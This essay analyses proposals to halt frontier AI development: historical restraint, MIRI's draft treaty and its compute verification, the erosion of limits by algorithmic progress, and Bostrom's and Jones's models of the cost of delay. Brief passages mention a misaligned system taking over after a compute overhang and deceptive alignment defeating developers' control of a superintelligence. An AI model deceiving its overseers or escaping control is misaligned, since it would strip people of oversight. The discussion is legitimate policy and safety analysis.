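| Biological weapons | Little to the United States, more to the Soviet Union | Governments | Not reliably | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union | It has popular civilian uses |
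| Nuclear weapons | Very, to countries that feared attack | Dozens of governments | Often | Mostly, though nine countries have them | A finished model can spread as a file |
| Cloned and edited babies | Not very, given the alternatives | Scientists, doctors and national regulators | Only after a birth, in He's case | Mostly, with one famous breach | One breach could be fatal to everyone |
| Mirror bacteria | Hardly at all | Scientists, funders and governments | Few early signs | So far | Developers want the dangerous system itself |

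### Did anyone want what they gave up?

Five cases are too few to establish a rule. Famous successes may also be misleading, because a technology is easy to give up when few people want it. In the table, restraint looks most secure for the technologies that were worth least, with nuclear weapons as the main exception.

Maas thinks there is also a bias in the opposite direction. History books give much more attention to weapons that were built and used than to those a committee rejected, and historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. One is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which never got past the design stage. Another, more closely related to AI, dates from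 the early 1990s, when the American defense research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

Many of these cases are weak evidence of deliberate restraint. English inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found gasoline engines more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases". Those cases are enough to refute the claim that only technical failure stops a technology, but we can't tell from them how often restraint succeeds, because the list leaves out failed attempts. In 1949,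 for example, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later, and both superpowers had tested one by the end of 1955.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* addresses the problem with a stricter test. Someone must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and given it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, has investigated three candidates from its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

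AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Rick Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the necessary experiments. In the United States, regulators have made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Korzekwa thinks regulators can resist such large benefits partly because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something good.

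He mainly doubts whether anyone in particular was tempted to build these technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people, but the company that builds the plant can't charge them for it. A technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world and much less to anyone able to build it. The cases are therefore better evidence that societies give up large benefits than that companies give up large profits.

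### Where AI is harder to give up

Maas observes that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop, offered an uncertain reward, and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create and can sell each model while they work on the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which gives politicians more reason to protect the industry.

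Restraint is especially difficult once an AI model has been built, because the model can be copied. A country that obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, while anyone who steals a finished model needs only the computers to run it. Pathogens can also multiply, so the biological cases are a better guide here than the nuclear one. Korzekwa adds that the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so rules that prevent most plants prevent most of the danger. If one AI system could threaten the whole world, rules that prevented most such systems would still be inadequate.

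AI development is also harder to monitor. A nuclear power plant is easy to recognize soon after construction begins, but Korzekwa points out that a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The same model may also serve both a hospital and an army. Vaccine factories pose this problem in biology, where nobody has solved it.

The most awkward difference may be that AI has no clear line between what is useful and what is dangerous. A ban on mirror bacteria could still allow useful mirror molecules, since a drug doesn't need to reproduce. The general ability that makes an AI system useful is also much of what could make it dangerous, and it grows too gradually for there to be an obvious stopping point. Taboos may not help much either. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened after the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, and within two years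 the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. That field was small enough for one respected scientist to change what others were willing to study. AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built their careers on it, so a taboo would have to persuade them to give up their current work.

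## Checking and enforcing a halt

A halt is an enforced international stop to frontier AI development. Governments would need ways to detect a country that kept training new models in secret and to make it stop. Inspection would also help honest rivals trust each other enough to hold back.

Nearly every detailed plan relies on controlling computer chips. Finished models and training methods are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to make or hide.

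### Why chips are the usual point of control

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory used in the chips. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still follow most new chips by watching a small number of factories.

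Large sites are also easy to spot. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

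After finding the chips, inspectors would still need to know what they are being used for. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so inspectors could install slow cables between them. This would let a chatbot go on answering questions but make large-scale training impractical.

### What the draft agreement would require

In November 2025, Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, published the full text of a treaty that would put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. They call the treaty's numbers best guesses.

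The treaty would have to cover every country. By one estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other countries. A technical body would do the daily work.

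The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count the operations used in training.

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
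| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban would cover models much less advanced than today's best. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using these models, but could add no more than 10^23 operations of training to any of them. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

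Within 120 days, each country would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites it had declared to the technical body. Large data centers could stay where they were, and the owners of smaller groups could still use their chips remotely after the move. Governments would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. The limit of 16 follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24.

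Under the timetable in the appendix, governments would find sites with over 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with over 1,000 by the tenth and those with over 100 by the hundredth, but finding the smallest could take two years. Scher and colleagues evidently don't expect every country to meet the 120-day deadline that they themselves set.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

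The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. For prohibited topics, the restriction covers funding, teaching and publishing. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations.

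A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what was in the building. The other country would have to fall back on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

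Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data center.

The agreement would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and once there are strong controls on misuse. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but in practice it would gain very little by doing so. It would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips, and members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

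### Which measures already exist

Three of the same researchers had already graded 35 possible measures by how developed the technology was, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025). They gave 15 the top grade, meaning no technological obstacle remains. They judged that another 12 need significant work and that 8 lack even a working prototype. The table gives examples.

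| Task | No technological obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers | Moving chips into declared sites | Hardware that reports a chip's location |
| Control new chips | Detecting new factories, confirming that a factory has shut | Inspecting working factories, restricting equipment | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
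| Control the use of chips | Monitoring at the data center | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips, limits on home computers |
| Restrict research | Keeping track of researchers | Defining what to prohibit, monitoring research | AI auditors that detect prohibited work |
| Contain existing models | Limiting the release of open models | Protecting models from theft | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |

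The measures that are ready mostly involve sending inspectors into buildings. The missing ones would make a halt easier to tolerate, because a government could confirm what a rival's chips were doing without stationing inspectors next to them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls good enough to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. The grades are preliminary and concern only technology, so espionage gets the top grade even though no country will consent to it.

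Governments could also halt all production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues like this option because a rival can easily verify that a factory is idle. But existing chips would stay in use, so a halt would achieve less the longer governments waited. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in two years.

### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would put more of the enforcement into the hardware. A chip might be limited to a set number of operations, need a license to keep running, or work only with a fixed set of other chips. Governments would also track chips from factory to user, check who was buying them, and limit exports and production.

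They compare the system to taxation. Employers withhold income tax before employees receive their wages, and auditors later look for evaders. A limit built into a chip works like withholding, because it prevents a violation that an inspector might discover too late. But Barnett and colleagues say that controls of this kind are among the measures that lack a working prototype, and Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of their mechanisms aren't ready. If governments wanted a halt next year, they would have to rely on inspectors.

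The two plans also respond differently to better training methods. Under the pause button, experts would lower the compute limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. The MIRI draft allows for lower limits too, but it is also meant to stop training methods from improving. None of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues list restricts research.

### How better methods erode a compute limit

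Suppose a treaty permits 10^24 operations and some dangerous capability requires 100 times as many. If algorithmic progress makes training r times as efficient each year, the requirement falls to the permitted level after

ln 100 / ln r years

The results below are arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Yearly improvement | Years until the capability comes within the limit |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
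| 60-fold | 1.1 |

All three rates are uncertain. Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Given that study's margin of error, the 4.2 years could be anywhere from under three to nearly eight. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, later used models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate a rate closer to sixfold. The sixtyfold rate comes from a LessWrong post by Scher, who called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. That rate describes how fast smaller models catch up with a capability that a leading model already has, so it may overstate how quickly anyone would reach a new capability.

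The limit for unmonitored training would become less effective in the same way. It is 100 times lower than the threshold for the ban, so at the threefold rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 after 4.2 years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling anybody. Governments could keep lowering both limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

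This is why they would restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Progress can come in jumps, which would give inspectors less warning than steady improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own. A different approach to AI might need so few specialized chips that the treaty's main method of control would fail.

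A halt might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. The measured rates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their spending on AI. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large models. Smaller models also improve by learning from the output of larger ones, and a halt would stop the supply of new large models. The sixtyfold rate therefore seems especially unlikely to last long.

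One reason to doubt that a halt would work is that existing models could keep helping people do research. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. That judgment is much less secure now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. If existing models can do useful research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as what people train, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

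### Objections to the draft

A government could sign the agreement and keep a secret project. If the draft's figures are right, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, while 1,000 would need more than three years. A project large enough to be dangerous soon is therefore probably large enough for intelligence agencies to find. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, 1,000 chips could do the work of today's 10,000 after about two years, and Scher and colleagues don't know whether agencies could find a site that small. They hope that somebody working on a secret project would report it out of fear of the result.

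Chips already sold are also a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The existing stock matters even if new chips soon outnumber it, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. If a tenth of the lower estimate ended up at one hidden site, that site would have 10,000 chips. Investigators could search sales records, question technicians and buy chips back, which would work well against private owners, but a government hiding its own stock would be much harder to catch. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, but a secret training run might need only a few months.

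Restrictions on research would affect people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the subject. An unfamiliar approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so monitoring the famous researchers could miss it.

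For comparison, the draft cites the center that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work after the Cold War by paying for their research. Paying people to do other work is more humane than threatening them, and probably works better. The draft also calls for penalties severe enough to deter, and a footnote suggests that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. The legal position is uncertain even in the United States, which already restricts some nuclear information by default, because the courts have never settled whether such restrictions are constitutional when private citizens produce the information themselves.

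Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power applies strongly to this plan. American and Chinese inspectors would each have a veto over medium-sized training runs anywhere in the world, so a Chinese official could stop a British hospital from training a model. The two governments could also amend the treaty without other countries' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect it and would see only the new powers.

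The most serious objection is that enforcing the agreement could start a war. A member with credible evidence could attack a data center in a country that had never signed. The council would review the attack, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Only members would have promised not to retaliate for a justified attack, and some non-members might have nuclear weapons.

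Scher and colleagues answer that countries already act this way. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer program, and both bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written rules would make attacks rarer, because everyone would know in advance what would provoke one. That could be right when the evidence is clear, but a government could misjudge what a foreign data center is doing, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could itself be a catastrophe. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. A small risk of war could be reasonable to accept for someone who puts that chance at 10%, as Scher and colleagues do for the sake of argument, but not for someone who thinks it negligible.

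Other proposals rely on threats instead of a treaty. Barnett and colleagues describe one called Superintelligence Strategy, in which countries deter each other from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage it. Without a treaty, the countries would have no agreed procedure for settling a dispute before one of them attacked.

### Diplomacy so far

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and a year later there is still little sign of it. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. But President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

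Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. In late September the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue there would include sharing AI testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

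It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither VOA nor the Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions a meeting of the dialogue.

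Both leaders have at least said they want some limits. Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). A halt to frontier development would very likely destroy that much value.

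The MIRI researchers also sketched six stages that might lead to their treaty and then to a safe superintelligence. The first stage includes a joint declaration on how to use AI responsibly, and the second includes secure channels between senior officials. In Shenzhen, the two governments produced an unwritten version of part of the first stage, and the incident channel would be part of the second. Limits on training, and tests of how to verify them, don't come until the third. Nothing the two governments have announced restricts what either may build, and Bessent said after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead".

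American policy on chips may make a later halt harder to verify. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under license because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most of the world's AI chips by watching TSMC and its suppliers, and will need access to Chinese factories too.

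## What delay would cost

A halt that governments could agree on and enforce would still be a mistake if people lost more by waiting than they gained in safety. The benefits of superintelligence would arrive later, and some people would die before they could enjoy them. If a temporary halt became permanent, the benefits would never arrive. Delay could also create dangers of its own, for example by leaving the world exposed to a pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped.

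### Whose interests count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives would be lost if technological development were delayed. An advanced civilization could spread through our local supercluster of galaxies, which contains about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. Someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible might conclude that people should develop technology as fast as they can.

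Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of even one billion years is 10 million.

That argument gives weight to people who don't exist yet. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad for the people it kills but not because it prevents others from being born. Bostrom pointed out in the same essay that speed matters much more on this view. Somebody who dies of old age next year gains nothing from a cure that arrives the year after, so people who hold this view have to weigh the risk of dying while waiting against the risk of a catastrophe.

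### A break-even example

The following numbers are illustrative. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as somebody switched it on, and that only people now alive count. About 0.75% of them would then die during a year's delay. The delay would save as many lives, on average, as were lost if it cut the risk of everyone's death by about 0.75 percentage points.

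The table shows how this figure moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original case | 0.75 |
| The risk at launch is 50% instead of small | 0.38 |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of the deaths | 0.38 |
| Each person who dies during the year loses 10 years of life, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
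| Other causes have a 0.1% chance per year of killing everyone, which superintelligence would remove | 0.85 |
| Future generations count, and nothing but AI threatens them | 0.0000001 |
| Future generations count, and other causes have a 0.1% chance per year of killing everyone | 0.1 |

A high risk at launch reduces the loss from delay, because many of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. Counting years of life instead of lives also reduces it, since most people who die in a given year are old. But if superintelligence could make old people young again, they would lose as much by dying early as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.75.

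If the cures took ten years to develop after launch, launching a year later would still delay them by a year, and about as many people would die because of that delay as if the cures were available at launch.

The break-even figure is useful only with an estimate of what a year of safety research achieves. Suppose the risk is 20%, so a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year reduces it by two points, and waiting is well worthwhile. If research removes only a hundredth, the first year reduces the risk by 0.2 points, and someone who counts only living people should launch now.

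### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to build superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

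(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%. In both cases the alternative is a permanent ban, so neither figure helps decide whether to wait a few years.

For that, Bostrom adds safety research. People die at a constant rate m₀ before launch (1/40 per year) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The risk starts at p and shrinks at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best time to wait is then

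t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
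| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research usually makes it pointless. The longest waits come in between.

Many of these waits are too short, because Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. His rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real figure. With a rate of 0.75% in the same formula, a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Eleven years is slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

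The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching immediately. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Bostrom says such changes don't overturn his basic result, which is fair when research is fast but not when it is slow.

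Even in his more cautious calculations, the best plan is very dangerous. One of them includes discounting, a better life after launch, and the assumption that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should build the system quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system itself. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after the system is built, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly later. The best pause therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years. The advice to hurry beforehand depends on these rates,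 which are guesses. It also depends on developers being able to keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it, which people worried about deceptive alignment doubt.

Some commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejected its starting point because living people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and a count of their own remaining years leaves out these wishes. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another defended Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people mostly care about those already alive. But someone can care more about a living child than about one born in a thousand years and still think extinction much worse than eight billion ordinary deaths. Bostrom replied that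 he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, only as one part of ethics worth examining.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses an operation for herself, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests also differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. But age doesn't determine people's opinions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

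### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones looked at money as well as lifespan in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money, so at some point they should stop using the AI.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly risk of extinction (1%) is 10, so people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for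 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case.

In his second model, people face the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
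|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because money can improve life only up to a limit. Longer life has no such limit in the model, so halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, can justify a risk of more than one in four. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine.

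Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. On the same reasoning, Bostrom's 97% limit would make it acceptable to kill almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which few people would agree to. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, which would lower the acceptable risks.

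When Jones gives future people more weight, the acceptable risk rises to 91% in one case, where γ is 2, consumption becomes infinite and the death rate halves. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Never using AI would deprive every future generation of longer lives, while a delay would deprive only the generations that live through it. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety research can still reduce the risk. *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that it was best to pause in some cases.

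Spending more on research might reduce the risk without a delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). But more spending can't replace a delay if researchers have to study each model for years or need one discovery before they can make the next.

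### A pause that never ends

If a pause became permanent, people would face Jones's choice between now and never. For most people alive today, a permanent pause would be little worse than a 60-year delay, since they would die before the 60 years were up. But for future generations it could be an enormous loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. His 10-million-year figure therefore doesn't support a delay that might never end.

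Suppose that launching now has a 20% chance of causing extinction, that a pause would reduce this to 10%, and that a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. Launching now then has an 80% chance of going well, and pausing has a 0.9 × (1 − k) chance, where k is the chance that the pause never ends. Pausing is better only if k is below about 11%. Most people would consider a permanent ban far less bad than extinction, since everybody would go on living, so they could reasonably accept a much higher k.

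Bostrom suggests how a temporary pause might become permanent. Whenever the launch date arrived, people with decades left to live might prefer to wait a little longer, and by the next date a new generation might prefer the same. Competition would probably break this pattern, so the danger is greatest when one body controls AI everywhere. The agreement that best prevents cheating is therefore also the most likely to last too long. The MIRI draft treaty has no end date and its council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could presumably prolong the halt.

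Grace found the fear that AI research would never restart so strange that she thought she must be missing part of the argument. The profits that make a pause hard to start would also make it hard to maintain, which is one reason to share her doubts. Few advocates of a pause want it to be permanent, either. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, though after a very long delay. Legislators could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by having it expire unless they voted to renew it, but it might then expire before safety methods were ready.

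### Compute overhang

A pause could also make AI progress more sudden when it ended. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to Grace's essay. He argued that slowing AI down would make it easier for a later misaligned system to take over, because chips and training methods would keep improving in the meantime. The unused capacity that builds up is called a compute overhang. Nora Belrose made a similar argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written during the debate that followed the pause letter.

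If governments stopped large training runs for two years but allowed everything else, developers could then do a training run 90 times as effective as before. This assumes that computing capacity grows tenfold in that time, as in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, and that training methods become three times as efficient each year (10 × 3 × 3 = 90). Without a pause, developers would have reached the same point through a series of models and learned from the faults of each one. After the pause, they might skip most of that series. At the same rates, a six-month pause would lead to a jump of only about threefold.

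These figures probably overstate the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still need many to run existing models. Training methods would probably improve more slowly. Governments could also end the pause in stages, gradually raising the limit on training compute and requiring a safety review at each step.

A halt could avoid much of this jump by also covering chip production and research on better methods. But that would have greater downsides than a pause on training alone, because it would leave fewer chips for uses that nobody considers dangerous and require the intrusive controls on research described earlier.

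### Protection against other catastrophes

Superintelligence might protect people from dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom suggests that an aligned system could counter new biological weapons, help governments avoid wars and warn them about the consequences of their decisions. If so, every year without it would carry some extra risk of catastrophe.

For people who care mainly about future generations, the risk of extinction from other causes is a much better reason to hurry than the stars are. In the break-even table, a 0.1% yearly chance of such an extinction raises the cut in AI risk needed to break even from almost nothing to 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) studied this balance in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but calls any such estimate very speculative. Only dangers that could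 cause extinction count here, which excludes most wars and pandemics.

Only an aligned superintelligence would provide this protection, and a misaligned one would be worse than many of the dangers it was supposed to prevent. AI is also creating some of the danger, for example by making pathogens easier to design. As Bostrom points out, a pause would leave existing models in use, but it would stop developers from adding more capable ones. If the pause allowed specialized AI, governments could use it to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. If specialized AI also led to a way to slow aging, people now alive could wait much longer for a safe superintelligence.

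Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire besides driving work to less careful rivals. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where the public would know less about it. A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another. If a pause came too early and seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse another one when they needed it. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and several depend on how governments design the pause. He adds that even a failed call for a pause could do good, because governments might fund more safety research as a compromise.

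## How restraint and safety research affect each other

A delay is worth its cost only if safety researchers make good use of it, so the case for restraint depends partly on the case for research. One formula puts the two side by side:

chance of catastrophe = chance that somebody builds superintelligence × chance of catastrophe if they do

Restraint mainly lowers the chance that somebody builds dangerous AI, while safety research mainly lowers the chance of catastrophe if somebody does.

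### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of building is 90% and the danger is 20%.

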